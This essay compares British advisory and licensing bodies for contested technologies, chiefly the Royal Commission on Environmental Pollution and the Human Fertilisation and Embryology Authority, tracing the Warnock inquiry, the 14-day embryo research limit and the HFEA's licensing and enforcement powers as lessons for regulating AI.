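# What made British technology advisory and licensing bodies effective, and what it implies for AI

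## The bodies compared and how to judge whether they worked

An arm's-length body is a public organisation that a government department funds or sponsors but does not direct from day to day. The Cabinet Office held data on 295 of them in 2019/20, according to the Institute for Government's *Public bodies*, and their work ranges from running prisons to licensing drivers. Since 1970 governments have also turned to public bodies at some distance from ministers for help with contested technologies, including nuclear power, the creation of human embryos in the laboratory and, more recently, artificial intelligence. Some of these are advisory bodies, which can only make recommendations. Others are licensing bodies, which have more power because nobody may lawfully carry out the activity they license without their permission.

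Two of the bodies compared here have left the fullest records. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) has licensed fertility clinics and embryo research since 1991. The Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution (RCEP) was a standing expert panel that advised government from 1970 until ministers abolished it in 2011. Their history is relevant to AI because Britain has a public body that tests the most capable AI models, the AI Security Institute (AISI), but has not settled what powers or legal standing such a body should have.

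### Forms of public body

The government classifies a public body by "the degree of freedom that body needs from ministerial control", according to the Cabinet Office's *Public Bodies Handbook*. Its current guidance, *Public bodies*, recognises three classes of arm's-length body. An executive agency, such as the Met Office, has its own management but remains legally part of its ministry. A non-departmental public body, such as the Environment Agency, is outside the ministry and works within a framework that ministers set. A non-ministerial department, such as the Food Standards Agency, is a government department without its own minister.

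A body's class is a poor guide to what it can do, and the Institute for Government thinks the arm's-length label can be arbitrary. Defence Equipment and Support, which buys weapons for the armed forces, described itself as an executive agency in its accounts as early as 2015, but the Cabinet Office did not count it as an arm's-length body until 2020, with no obvious change in how it ran. Four forms, more specific than these classes, matter for the bodies compared here.

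A royal commission is a committee that the government appoints, in the name of the Crown, to investigate a subject and advise on it. Most disband once they have reported, but the RCEP continued. It was set up by royal warrant, a formal order of the monarch, rather than by an Act of Parliament, so ministers could end it without legislation.

An advisory committee does similar work closer to a ministry. Its members are outside specialists who serve in a personal capacity. The minister appoints them, and the sponsor department (the ministry that funds the body) usually lends a few civil servants as a secretariat. The committee has no accounts or legal personality of its own. The Cabinet Office distinguishes these committees from "expert committees", which sit inside the ministry and do not count as arm's-length bodies. It expects both to give advice free of political control. But expert committees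 are exempt from much of the review that arm's-length bodies undergo, and officials rather than the minister may choose their members.

An Act of Parliament creates a statutory regulator and sets its duties and powers. The main practical effect is that ministers normally need new legislation to close the regulator or change its job. They can still influence it in other ways. For example, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 makes the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority a separate legal person, but lets the Secretary of State decide how many ordinary members it has and who they are. The Act also requires the minister to put the Authority's annual report before both Houses of Parliament. A statutory body need not have the power to license. The Climate Change Committee was also set up by an Act, but it can only advise, although ministers are legally required to respond to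 its advice.

A unit inside a ministry has the least separation of all. A minister can create one without legislation and staff it with civil servants. According to the Cabinet Office handbook, such offices and taskforces usually last less than three years. The AI Security Institute (AISI) is one of these units. It describes itself on its website as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so strictly speaking it is not an arm's-length body. In July 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, merged that department with the business department, as Civil Service World reported in *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives 'digital' back to DCMS* (2026). In October the institute's website still used the old department's name.

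The Institute for Government observes that, of all public bodies, those with advisory functions tend to have the most independence from ministerial control. A likely reason is that ministers can ignore advice, and so risk little by leaving the advisers alone. Along this range, then, independence from ministers does not increase with power over others.

### The bodies in outline

The HFEA grew out of a committee of inquiry that the philosopher Mary Warnock chaired from 1982 to 1984. The committee wanted a regulator independent of government, health authorities and research institutions, as the HFEA's chief executive, Peter Thompson, recalls in *The HFEA at 30*. The sector the HFEA regulates has grown from just over 6,000 in vitro fertilisation (IVF) patients in 1991 to more than 52,000 in 2023, according to its briefing for peers, *House of Lords debate* (2026).

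The RCEP had a much wider remit, which included "the future possibilities of danger to the environment", and it published 33 reports. The Climate Change Committee is a small body that advises on emissions targets and reports to Parliament each year on progress. The explanatory notes to the *Climate Change Act 2008* provide for a chair and five to eight members, whom British and devolved ministers appoint jointly.

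Two older advisory bodies serve as contrasts. The Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs advises ministers on how tightly the law should control particular drugs. The Southwood Working Party, a small group of scientists, advised ministers in 1988 and 1989 on BSE, or "mad cow disease". The government set up the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation in 2018 to advise on the ethics of data and AI. It set up AISI in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025.

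| Body | Dates | Legal basis | Main power | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution | 1970–2011 | Royal warrant | Advise, usually on topics of its own choosing | Ministers abolished it |
| Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs | Since the early 1970s | Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 | Advise | Survived the closures of 2010–15 |
| Warnock committee | 1982–84 | Ministerial appointment | Recommend | Disbanded after reporting; Parliament legislated in 1990 |
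| Southwood Working Party | 1988–89 | Ministerial appointment | Recommend | Disbanded after reporting |
| Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority | Since 1991 | Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 | Grant, refuse and withdraw licences | Operating |
| Climate Change Committee | Since 2008 | Climate Change Act 2008 | Advise, with a duty on ministers to respond | Operating |
| Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation | 2018–24 | None | Advise | Government renamed it and kept it as a unit inside a ministry |
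| AI Security Institute | Since 2023 | None | Test models with developers' agreement | Operating; its parent ministry merged in 2026 |

### Why Britain asked outsiders

Most of the bodies in the table are panels of outsiders advising officials who are not specialists. *The Enigma of Expertise*, the legal scholar Elizabeth Fisher's essay on Susan Owens's history of the RCEP, explains why. Fisher starts from the premise that every modern democracy needs experts to do what voters expect of it, but that rule by experts is hard to reconcile with rule by the people. She argues that most countries have managed this tension by putting expertise in a "black box", as a contained resource to draw on only in certain circumstances, but Britain never took to this approach.

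She gives several reasons. Britain had no strong doctrine of the separation of powers, and its courts were slow to recognise administrative law as a subject, so nobody worked out a theory of the expert official. Edwin Chadwick had tried and failed in the nineteenth century to build something like a Prussian bureaucracy. The Northcote–Trevelyan report of 1854 then promoted the generalist civil servant as the ideal. Lawyers also distrusted experts. E. C. S. Wade wrote in 1930 that the expert was "a notoriously bad judge", and Lord Hewart, then the Lord Chief Justice, complained that year that expert officials worked out of sight, where nobody could question them.

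Later reformers wanted more expertise in government but were wary of technocrats. The Fulton Report of 1968 called for more specialist knowledge in the civil service but also warned against cutting officials off from the outside world. The Robens Report, which led to the Health and Safety Executive, proposed pooling expertise but refused to define it by academic qualifications. By then, the established arrangement was for experts to advise a largely generalist civil service, and the RCEP fitted it well. Its members came from many disciplines, and it saw itself as a "committee of experts" rather than an "expert committee".

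The Institute for Government offers a simpler explanation, that separate bodies can recruit specialists and keep knowledge that a general department might lose. The two accounts are compatible, since a specialist would find it hard to build a career in a ministry of generalists. Fisher's account better explains why the adviser's position was precarious. If officials and ministers regard expertise as one contribution among several, an adviser has to persuade them every time. Her account fits the committees better than the HFEA, which Parliament empowered to make binding decisions. AISI also departs from the pattern, because the state has brought technical researchers into the ministry itself.

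### Three tests of effectiveness

The simplest test is whether anyone acted on what the body decided or advised. For a licensing body, this means that clinics and laboratories comply, and for an advisory body, it means that ministers adopt its recommendations. As early as April 1983, an MP named Cartwright asked for a list of all the RCEP's recommendations and of those the government had implemented (Hansard 1983).

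Counting accepted recommendations is a fair measure only over a long period. In 1976 the RCEP proposed a system of integrated pollution control, covering releases to air, water and land together. *The Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution*, a 2006 article by Lawton, Owens and Eddy, reports that the government of the day found the proposal too radical, but that something very like it was in force thirty years later. A count made in 1983 would have recorded the proposal as a failure. Counting also favours timid advisers, since one that recommends only what ministers already intend will score perfectly.

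For a contested technology, it also matters whether the activity went ahead within limits that held. A body that blocks everything or permits everything fails this test. Limits can change and still hold, as when Parliament amended the embryology Act in 2008 after open debate, but evasion is evidence that they have failed. The HFEA told peers in June 2026 that some firms now offer every part of fertility treatment online except the steps, such as egg collection, that must by law take place in a licensed clinic. Part of the business can therefore move outside the rules even if the rules stay the same. This test suits the HFEA best and applies only loosely to the RCEP, most of whose reports dealt with pollution in general.

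The last test is whether the body survived and kept its trust. Survival is easier to observe. In July 2026 the HFEA's sponsor department, the Department of Health and Social Care, published a new framework agreement with it that runs to 2029. A body can lose trust while it is still operating, as the Climate Change Committee is. In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the Act that created the committee. Ward (2025) disputes this pledge at length in *Badenoch makes false claims in attack on Climate Change Act*. When one of the main parties proposes to abolish a body by legislation, that body has lost some trust, even if its staff and budget are unchanged.

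Abolition is weak evidence of failure. *Tidying of the quangos* (Foster, 2016) reports that the coalition government of 2010 to 2015 abolished more than 190 public bodies and merged over 160 more into fewer than 70. The RCEP was among those abolished. The environment department said at the time that government now did most of what its arm's-length bodies did "as a matter of course", in a statement that the British Ecological Society reproduced in *Defra Abolishes Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution*. Taken at face value, this means that the RCEP was closed because it had succeeded. But a government that wanted to save money or be rid of a critic could have given the same explanation.

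### Difficulties of inference

Eight bodies are very few, and they differ from one another in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell which differences mattered. For example, the HFEA, the Climate Change Committee and the drugs council survived the closures of 2010 to 2015, while the RCEP did not. All three survivors are backed by Acts, whereas the RCEP had only its warrant, so it is reasonable to guess that statutory footing protected them. Licensing power seems not to have been necessary, since two of the three only advise. But the survivors also had narrower and more definite jobs than the RCEP, and ministers would have found it harder to say that departments already did them. Four cases are too few to separate this explanation from the statutory one.

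We also cannot observe what would have happened without a given body. British emissions fell while the economy grew, and many observers give the Climate Change Committee some of the credit. *The role and influence of the UK's Committee on Climate Change* (2018), a London School of Economics brief, reports this but says only that independent bodies appear to have made a material difference in Britain. Power stations were giving up coal in the same years, partly because of European rules and the price of gas. The HFEA's safety figures have the same problem. Incidents occurred in fewer than 1% of more than 100,000 cycles of treatment, storage or donation in 2024/25, but Britain has no unlicensed fertility sector for comparison. Even the RCEP's best-known success, the government's reversal on lead in petrol in 1983, came at the height of a public controversy that might have forced the change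 anyway.

The sample also favours famous bodies. People write about the RCEP because it was unusual, and a study of famous commissions would make the form look better than it is. The Institute for Government's *The lost world of royal commissions* offers a rough corrective by listing all 37 that governments have set up since 1945. Four never reported. Of the 33 that did, 20 took at least two years to produce a first report, and their impact was mixed. Harold Wilson, who set up ten royal commissions, including the RCEP, complained that they "take minutes and waste years". A commission on legal services made 369 recommendations in 1979, and the government took four years to give a cool reply. Two commissions on criminal justice, where the parties were close to agreement, led to major and lasting legislation. Commissions on social policy and the constitution, where the parties were further apart,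 generally did less.

Much of the history comes from people who took part in it. Owens, the RCEP's historian, was a member from 1998 to 2008, and John Lawton was its chairman when he, Owens and Tom Eddy wrote about its record. *Knowledge, Expertise and the Policy Process* (O'Hare 2016) notes that the commission's former secretary spoke when scholars met in 2016 to discuss Owens's book. Insider history is still useful, because members know things that the files do not contain, and Fisher, an outsider, never had the impression that Owens was defending the RCEP. The risk lies mostly in claims about cause, because a participant will naturally credit a report for the reform that followed it.

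An organisation's self-criticism needs the same caution. The HFEA's complaint to peers that it has no power to fine clinics is accurate, but the HFEA made it in a briefing calling for wider powers. The *Independent review of the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA)* (2023) is more independent, but not fully, because the sponsor department appoints the lead reviewer in such reviews.

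## How the Warnock inquiry set limits on embryo research before licensing began

Since 1 August 1991, anyone who creates, keeps or uses a human embryo outside the body has needed a licence from the HFEA, as its *Chair's letter* (1991) told clinics. This was thirteen years after the birth of the first baby conceived by IVF. In that time a committee of inquiry proposed limits on embryo research, doctors and scientists regulated the field themselves, and the House of Commons voted first to ban the research and later to license it. Parliament had therefore settled the hardest moral question, whether to allow embryo research, before the HFEA opened, which partly explains the regulator's record.

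### From the first IVF birth to a committee of inquiry

In IVF, an embryologist fertilises eggs in the laboratory and a doctor transfers one or more of the resulting embryos to the womb. Louise Brown's birth in July 1978 showed that this could work. It also meant that laboratories could create embryos and experiment on them without ever transferring them, which no British statute covered. Peter Braude, an embryo researcher in the 1980s, recalls that even the British Medical Association thought such experiments "unprofessional". In his account, summarised in BioNews' *How Did We Get Here?*, ministers appointed a committee because they did not know what else to do.

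The government set up the inquiry in July 1982 and asked it to recommend "policies and safeguards", according to Hansard (1984), the official record of Parliament. Warnock's fifteen fellow members came from many professions. One of them, the developmental biologist Anne McLaren, did much to work out where in an embryo's development the committee might draw a line.

The members sought evidence from as many points of view as they could find. Nearly 300 organisations and specialists sent submissions, as did 695 members of the public. *Ethics, Embryos, and Evidence* (Hammond-Browning, 2015) identified 97 submissions from organisations that were relevant to embryo research. Of these, 33 supported it, 36 opposed it and 28 took no clear position. The opponents included secular bodies such as Southampton University's law faculty, which wanted a legal ban, and the Royal College of General Practitioners,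 which objected that an embryo cannot consent. Supporters mostly hoped for progress on infertility and inherited disease, and many of them asked for a time limit or other controls. This count would be hard to check today because the House of Commons Library has mislaid most of the papers.

### The embryo's "special status"

The Warnock committee published its report in July 1984. It asked "how it is right to treat the human embryo" and declined to say when life or personhood begins. The majority concluded that the embryo had a special status and deserved some, but not absolute, protection in law. In their view, researchers owed a human embryo more respect than they owed a laboratory animal, but the benefits of research could outweigh that respect.

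Hammond-Browning calls this position gradualist, meaning that an embryo's claim to protection grows as it develops. Only one of the submissions she read, from the Council of Reform and Liberal Rabbis, stated that view clearly. So the committee did not reach its answer by adopting the most popular opinion. Nor did the majority agree on a philosophy. Warnock wrote two years later that members were "by no means unanimous" about the basis of their moral views, even where those views coincided.

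The Warnock inquiry recommended making it a crime to handle a human embryo outside the body without a licence. It said that researchers should not keep an embryo alive beyond 14 days after fertilisation, and that nobody should transfer an embryo to a woman after experimenting on it. It also recommended creating a statutory authority to license both research and treatment.

Members who disagreed put their reasons in signed dissents, which the committee printed with the report. Three members opposed all research that destroyed embryos, because they thought it wrong to create something that could become a person and then deliberately destroy it. Four others accepted research on embryos left over from treatment but opposed creating embryos for research. A third dissent concerned surrogacy. Seven of the sixteen members therefore rejected at least part of what the majority proposed on research,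 although all sixteen agreed that the embryo should have some legal protection. The dissents did not satisfy critics such as the anti-abortion charity LIFE, which called the treatment of its case "inadequate to the point of dishonesty" and the dissents "woefully weak-kneed".

### Why fourteen days

A faint line of cells called the primitive streak normally appears in the embryo at around 14 days and marks where the axis of the body will form. Before then, an embryo can split into twins. The majority took the streak as the point at which an individual begins to develop.

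The Warnock committee chose 14 days, a limit that researchers already knew and had shown they could accept. The Medical Research Council, which funds research on the government's behalf, had put it in its guidelines, and an American government advisory board had proposed it in 1979. Two Scottish medical bodies had suggested 21 days instead, and Glasgow University's medical faculty wanted research to stop before the point when an embryo would implant in the womb.

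A number was also much easier to enforce than a moral principle. If the law had allowed research until an embryo acquired moral standing, each inspector would have had to decide when that was, and each prosecution would have reopened the question. With a 14-day limit, an inspector needs only the date of fertilisation and the date the laboratory destroyed the embryo. Warnock gave this reason herself, saying that "everyone can count up to 14, and everyone can keep and examine records" (quoted in BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research*).

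Parliament later wrote both the primitive streak and the 14-day limit into the 1990 Act. No licence can authorise keeping or using an embryo once the streak has appeared, and the law treats it as having appeared by the end of 14 days at the latest, not counting time in frozen storage. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent body that studies the ethics of biology and medicine, notes that "primitive streak rule" would be a more accurate name than "14-day rule". If the streak appeared on day 13, the experiment would have to end a day early. But the fixed limit avoids arguments about whether the streak has appeared in a particular embryo.

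People could accept the 14-day limit for different reasons. Many scientists were satisfied because most of the useful experiments of the time took place before then. The Maternity Alliance, a charity that gave evidence, cared that the nervous system had not begun to form. The limit could not satisfy anyone who believed that an embryo was a person from fertilisation. The Baptist Union and the Presbyterian Church in Ireland had been willing to accept research that benefited the embryo itself, but opposed all embryo research after reading the report. The Royal College of General Practitioners became less opposed. It told the government that its members could not agree on the ethics, and asked for a licensing authority to deal with cases in the meantime.

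### Enoch Powell's bill

The report had no legal force, and its opponents acted before the government did. On 5 December 1984 Enoch Powell, a former Conservative minister who was by then an Ulster Unionist MP, presented the Unborn Children (Protection) Bill, with sponsors from several parties. The bill would have made it a crime to possess a human embryo except to transfer it to a patient. Even fertilising an egg for treatment would have needed a minister's authority. On 15 February 1985 the Commons approved the bill in principle by 238 votes to 66. The Spectator's *Notes* (1985) judged that the vote had "probably destroyed" any chance of a comprehensive law based on the Warnock report.

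But Powell was a backbencher, and a backbencher's bill gets very little debating time unless the government provides more. Ministers were too divided to provide it. The Spectator's *Save Life and the Bill* (1985) reported that senior Conservatives, including the chief whip, had voted for the bill, but most of the Cabinet had abstained. Braude and other scientists wrote briefings for MPs and sat in the corridors of Parliament through the night while a committee debated amendments. Patients at Bourn Hall, a fertility clinic, sent petitions warning that the bill would make treatment harder. Hansard (1985) records that on 7 June a Conservative MP, Andrew Bowden, moved that the House should sit for as long as the bill needed. Opponents made long speeches to prevent a vote, and time ran out.

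The research therefore survived because of parliamentary procedure, even though most MPs who voted wanted to stop it. If ministers had given Powell's bill a few more hours of debate, Britain might well have banned embryo research within a year of the Warnock report, however well reasoned the report was.

### A licensing authority without legal force

In March 1985 the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a Voluntary Licensing Authority to fill the gap until Parliament legislated. It issued separate licences to clinics for IVF and to researchers for work with eggs, sperm or embryos. According to AIM25's archive catalogue entry, *Joint Medical Research Council and RCOG Voluntary Licensing Authority*, a centre applied with details of any research it planned, members of the authority normally visited it, and the authority then decided. The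 HFEA later used the same basic procedure, backed by law.

Hansard (1985) lists the thirteen members, including Dame Mary Donaldson, who was in the chair. The council and the college each nominated four people, nearly all of them doctors or scientists, and jointly chose four more: a social psychologist, a theologian, a former ombudsman and the actress Susan Hampshire. Anne McLaren, who had sat on the Warnock committee, was one of the council's nominees. The operation cost £82,000 in 1985–86, according to Hansard (1986).

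No law obliged anyone to apply. As late as January 1990 a health minister, Baroness Hooper, told the Lords that IVF procedures were "not at present controlled by legislation". The authority's influence presumably came from its founders, since the Medical Research Council paid for embryo research and the college was the specialists' professional body. A private clinic that wanted neither grants nor the profession's good opinion could have ignored it. The council also had an obvious conflict of interest, because it had funded two embryo research programmes and now paid most of the costs of the body that decided whether such work could go ahead. The authority's outside members and published annual reports reduced the conflict but could not remove it.

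Even without compulsion, the authority was useful because by the time MPs voted on statutory licensing, they could look at several years of applications, visits and reports, whereas in 1985 they had only a proposal. The authority changed its name to the Interim Licensing Authority at the end of 1988, which made plain that its members expected a statutory body to replace it.

### The votes of 1990

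The government moved slowly. In December 1986 it consulted on a statutory licensing body, and 70% of those who replied favoured one like the one Warnock had proposed. A White Paper, a formal statement of plans for legislation, followed in 1987 and offered Parliament a choice between licensed research and a near-total ban. The Scientist's *UK Embryo Research Law Is Now In Embryo* called this "a neat sidestep" and reported that research teams were preparing for a battle, because earlier votes suggested four in five MPs were against them. In December 1988 the Conservative MP John Watts was still reminding the Commons of the large majorities for Powell's bill.

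Ministers finally introduced a bill with two versions of the clause on embryo research, one prohibiting it and the other permitting it under licence. Parliament could therefore set up a regulator for fertility treatment whichever way it decided on research. The parties let their members vote freely between the two versions. The Lords voted for licensed research in February 1990 by 234 to 80, and the Commons followed in April by 364 to 193. The bill became law on 1 November.

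Several things had changed since 1985. Michael Mulkay, a historian of the debate whose work Hammond-Browning draws on, stresses that scientists formed a united front while their religious opponents became divided. The scientists also changed their argument. Genetic disease had little place in early speeches in favour of research, but it was often the main topic of later ones. Braude gives much of the credit to a team at Hammersmith Hospital, which announced its first successes in testing embryos for inherited disease while Parliament was debating the bill. He calls the case for such testing "overwhelming and hard to vote against". Braude had helped to run the campaign, so he may overrate the effect of a scientific advance, but the timing and the change in the speeches support his account.

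Much of the 1990 majority for embryo research probably came from MPs who had not voted in 1985, which would mean that the 1985 result exaggerated how hostile the Commons was. Votes against research fell only from 238 to 193 between the two years, while votes in favour rose from 66 to 364. The 1985 vote took place on a Friday, when many MPs are away in their constituencies, and fewer than half took part. Some members no doubt changed their minds before the 1990 vote, and the 1987 general election replaced others.

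### Whether the limit was a compromise in biological dress

In 1985 the philosopher John Harris attacked the biological argument for the 14-day limit. He argued that if an embryo matters because it could become a person, it matters as much before the primitive streak appears as afterwards, because it already has that potential. In his view, the streak only shows how many potential people there are. Opponents of all embryo research make the same point about potential and conclude that the law should protect embryos from fertilisation. Among supporters of research, the British Humanist Society thought any time limit was either an unjustified restraint on science or irrelevant, and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists wanted ministers to supervise the limit without fixing it in law.

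Warnock accepted part of this. She agreed that the exact number was arbitrary, but not "in the sense that we drew it out of a hat". An embryo develops gradually, so any cutoff is partly a convention, as a voting age is. Her committee had also said openly that it needed "some precise decision" in order "to allay public anxiety", so it is unfair to accuse it of hiding a political choice behind science. The committee had a biological reason to choose a day near 14 rather than one near 5 or 50, and it needed a fixed day to secure public confidence.

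Harris also thought it evasive to ask how to treat the embryo without first deciding what it was. Hammond-Browning replies that the committee would never have agreed on what it was, and that an answer at either extreme could have undermined the Abortion Act 1967. Giving the embryo full moral status from conception would have implied repealing the Act, and giving it no status before birth would have removed the reason for the Act's time limits. This is a persuasive defence of the committee's tactics. It does not answer Harris's philosophical objection, but ministers had asked for recommendations they could turn into law.

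Anna Smajdor, an ethicist at the University of Oslo, has raised a more damaging objection. In 1990 no laboratory could keep an embryo alive for anything like 14 days, so the limit barely restricted scientists. When going further began to look feasible, they asked for an extension. Smajdor suggests, in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*, that the rule may have been only "a pragmatic symbol of what the public would accept". On this view, the limit's survival for a quarter of a century is not evidence that it restrained anyone. The limit was not tested until 2016, when two research teams reported growing embryos for 13 days. It has held since then, and laboratories have had to destroy embryos that they might have kept alive for longer. This is evidence that the limit can restrain research, but it covers only about ten of the limit's thirty-five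 years.

### Proposals to extend the limit to 28 or 30 days

In November 2024 the HFEA's board decided to recommend that the government extend the limit from 14 days to 28. Thompson, its chief executive, set out the reasoning in *The Embryo and the Regulator*. Scientists know little about development in the third and fourth weeks, and studying it might explain some early pregnancy failures and congenital diseases. The board also held that, since embryo research is lawful, it is right to learn as much as possible from each embryo. It heard the argument that researchers should first do more within 14 days, but decided that later stages would yield different knowledge. The Health Council of the Netherlands had favoured the same limit in 2023.

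The Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2026) went slightly further on 8 December, recommending a maximum of 30 days. The extra time would let researchers study more of how the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord, closes and how organs first form. The council had consulted specialists and a citizens' summit of about 110 people. Robin Lovell-Badge, a developmental biologist at the Francis Crick Institute, welcomed the proposal. Smajdor objected that the public had heard about the benefits from the scientists who stood to gain, and that earlier promises about embryonic stem cells now looked exaggerated.

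Both proposals would change how the limit works as well as its length. At present the same limit applies to every project. Under either plan, researchers who wanted to go beyond 14 days would have to justify a period for their particular experiment, and the HFEA would decide whether to allow it. The Nuffield Council would make that period an enforceable condition of the licence, so inspectors could still check compliance by counting days. But the regulator would have to judge how long to allow for each experiment, a decision Parliament made for it in 1990. Neither body can make the change itself, because the limit is in the Act and remains 14 days unless Parliament amends it.

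## How the embryology regulator licenses, inspects and punishes

In the 1990 Act, Parliament set a few limits on fertility treatment and embryo research, including the well-known 14-day rule. It left the HFEA to decide who may run a clinic, which research projects may go ahead and when a clinic must stop work. These powers are strong against anyone who handles an embryo without permission, but much weaker against a licensed clinic that sells its patients poor treatment. That weakness matters more now than in 1991, when the typical clinic belonged to the NHS or to the doctors who ran it. Most clinics are now private businesses, many of them in commercial groups, as the HFEA points out in its reform proposals, *Modernising fertility law* (2023).

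### What needs a licence and what cannot have one

The *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* requires a licence to work on embryos, store eggs or sperm, or treat a woman with donated eggs or sperm. A clinic does not need one to inseminate a woman with her partner's fresh, unprocessed sperm.

Some activities are illegal even for a licensed clinic. Besides setting the 14-day limit, the Act bans putting a human embryo into an animal. It also bans placing in a woman any embryo that is not a "permitted embryo", meaning one made from an egg from a woman's ovaries and sperm from a man's testes, with no alteration to its DNA. This rules out pregnancies from cloned or gene-edited embryos, or from embryos made with eggs or sperm grown from other cells in a laboratory. Scientists may still edit the genes of embryos for research if the HFEA agrees. It licensed the Francis Crick Institute in London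 to do so with the editing technique CRISPR, and calls this a regulatory world first.

Under section 41 of the Act, a person who does something that no licence could authorise faces up to ten years in prison. Doing licensable work without a licence, or giving false information to obtain one, usually carries a maximum of two years. In England and Wales a prosecution needs the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions, so the HFEA cannot prosecute on its own authority.

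These offences mainly threaten people who operate outside the system. A licensed clinic that communicates badly, overcharges or offers useless extras has usually committed none of them. The HFEA has to use its control over the licence to change how such a clinic behaves.

### The person responsible

An applicant for a licence must name one individual, known as the "person responsible", to supervise the work. Under section 16 of the Act, this person needs a suitable qualification in medicine, biology or nursing and at least two years of relevant experience if the licence is for a treatment clinic. The HFEA must also be satisfied with their character and with the premises. Section 17 makes the person responsible answerable for the staff, the equipment, the disposal of embryos and compliance with every condition of the licence.

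The law does not let the person responsible delegate these duties, so the HFEA always knows whom to hold to account. This worked well when the doctor in charge also owned the clinic. *Regulatory reform* (2022), an HFEA discussion paper for its advisers, reports that private equity firms now finance some clinics, and that a person responsible who works for a large group or an NHS trust may be unable to make the owners change anything. The company or trust can hold the licence. The Act requires the licence holder to be "suitable" but does not define the word, and nobody checks whether a private clinic's owners can afford to keep it open. If a clinic went bankrupt, its patients' frozen embryos could be left with nobody to look after them.

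Researchers must also show that their project needs human embryos and serves a purpose listed in the Act, such as understanding miscarriage or serious disease. The HFEA sends the proposal to outside scientists for peer review. A panel of senior staff then decides routine applications, and a licence committee drawn from the HFEA's members decides the harder ones.

### Licence conditions and the Code of Practice

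Before the HFEA can grant a licence, the applicant must acknowledge the licence's conditions in writing. Many are standard conditions that apply to every clinic. The HFEA can also add a condition for one clinic, for example to stop it treating patients with donated eggs while inspectors look into a problem.

Section 25 of the Act requires the HFEA to publish a code with guidance on the proper conduct of licensed work, as its *Code of Practice 6th edition* explains. Breaching the Code is not a crime, but the HFEA can take a breach into account in licensing decisions. The Code is easier to change than the Act because a revision needs ministers' approval but no new legislation. The HFEA's *Code of Practice update (April 2017)* revised the guidance on legal parenthood, egg sharing and the care of transgender patients. Parliament has overhauled the Act only once, in 2008.

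This arrangement lets the HFEA keep up with medical practice without needing Parliament to change the law, but the rules that are easiest to change are also the hardest to enforce.

### Inspections, incident reports and the register

Inspectors may enter licensed premises at any reasonable time, and the HFEA must arrange an inspection at least once every two years. A treatment licence can last five years, but the HFEA normally grants four so that renewals coincide with inspections. Since the pandemic, its inspectors have examined documents and data remotely before visiting. The *Independent review of the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA)* reports that the government's internal auditors gave this method their highest rating. Many clinics liked it, although some complained that inspectors checked the same things twice.

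Even a well-rated inspection process can miss dangers. In March 2024 the HFEA suspended the licence of the Homerton Fertility Centre in east London after problems with frozen embryos. The HFEA had inspected the clinic in February 2023 and extended its licence to 2026, according to an expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, and the clinic had an inspection rating of four out of five. Either the inspectors missed a weakness or it developed after they left, and both can happen under any system that relies on occasional visits.

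Between visits, the HFEA depends on clinics to report their own mistakes. The person responsible must notify it of any serious adverse event and send an analysis of the cause. This includes any mix-up of eggs, sperm or embryos, even if no patient is physically harmed. But patients with ovarian hyperstimulation syndrome, a sometimes dangerous reaction to fertility drugs, often go to a local hospital. The Act's strict confidentiality rules make it hard for the hospital and the clinic to share records, so the clinic may never hear of the case and so cannot report it. The HFEA calls this arrangement inadequate. Its figure of incidents in fewer than 1% of cycles is therefore probably too low, at least for this condition.

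The HFEA also keeps a register of every licensed treatment since 1991, which is how it knows that the average birth rate per fresh embryo transferred rose from 8% in 1991 to 22% in 2021. The register also lets people conceived with donated eggs or sperm find out about their donor. Those whose donors registered after 1 April 2005 can ask for the donor's name when they turn 18, and the first of them reached that age in October 2023. The HFEA expected 766 people to be eligible by the end of 2024 and 11,427 by 2030. The review found that the HFEA had prepared well for these requests, but that some donors had not kept their contact details up to date. The problem is made worse because the law requires a postal address rather than an email address.

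### Suspension, revocation and appeal

The HFEA can revoke a licence on any of several grounds, including false information in the application, unsuitable premises or a failure by the person responsible to do their duty. It must first give notice of its reasons. The clinic then has 28 days to ask to argue its case, in writing or in person. If the HFEA goes ahead, the clinic can demand that an appeals committee reconsider. The committee decides the case afresh, and nobody who made the original decision can sit on it. After that the clinic can go to the High Court, but only on a point of law.

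The HFEA can suspend a licence more quickly than it can revoke one. If it reasonably suspects that there are grounds for revocation and thinks the clinic must stop immediately, it can suspend the licence for up to three months and then renew the suspension. The clinic can ask the HFEA to reconsider, but the suspension stays in force until it decides. The HFEA still has to provide for patients in mid-treatment and for stored material. When it suspended Homerton's licence, it let patients who had started medication finish that cycle, and it required the clinic to go on storing eggs, sperm and embryos safely.

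Other sanctions are delayed if the clinic objects. In 2013 two fertility clinics challenged in court a new licence condition, T123, which capped the rate at which their patients had twins or triplets. In *Assisted Reproduction and Gynaecology Centre v Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority* (2013), Mrs Justice Patterson held that the HFEA had no power to make a condition take effect before the full appeal process was over (Inner Temple Library summary, 2013).

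The process can take many months and is expensive for both sides. It applies even when the HFEA wants to make the same change to every licence, so one clinic can delay a reform that all the others accept. The HFEA says this risk can deter it from making a change compulsory. Clinics need some protection, since losing a licence would end their business. They rarely appeal, but the number of appeals doesn't show how the threat of one can affect what the regulator attempts.

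### Mitochondrial donation from the laboratory to the first births

Mitochondria are small structures that supply a cell with energy. They carry a few genes of their own, which a child inherits only from its mother, and faults in these genes can cause severe or fatal disease. Mitochondrial donation aims to give an affected woman a healthy child who is genetically related to her. In pronuclear transfer, the version that British doctors have used, an embryologist fertilises both the woman's egg and a donor's egg. The embryologist then removes the nuclear DNA from the donor's fertilised egg and replaces it with the parents' nuclear DNA. The child gets nearly all its genes from its parents, but its mitochondria come almost entirely from the donor.

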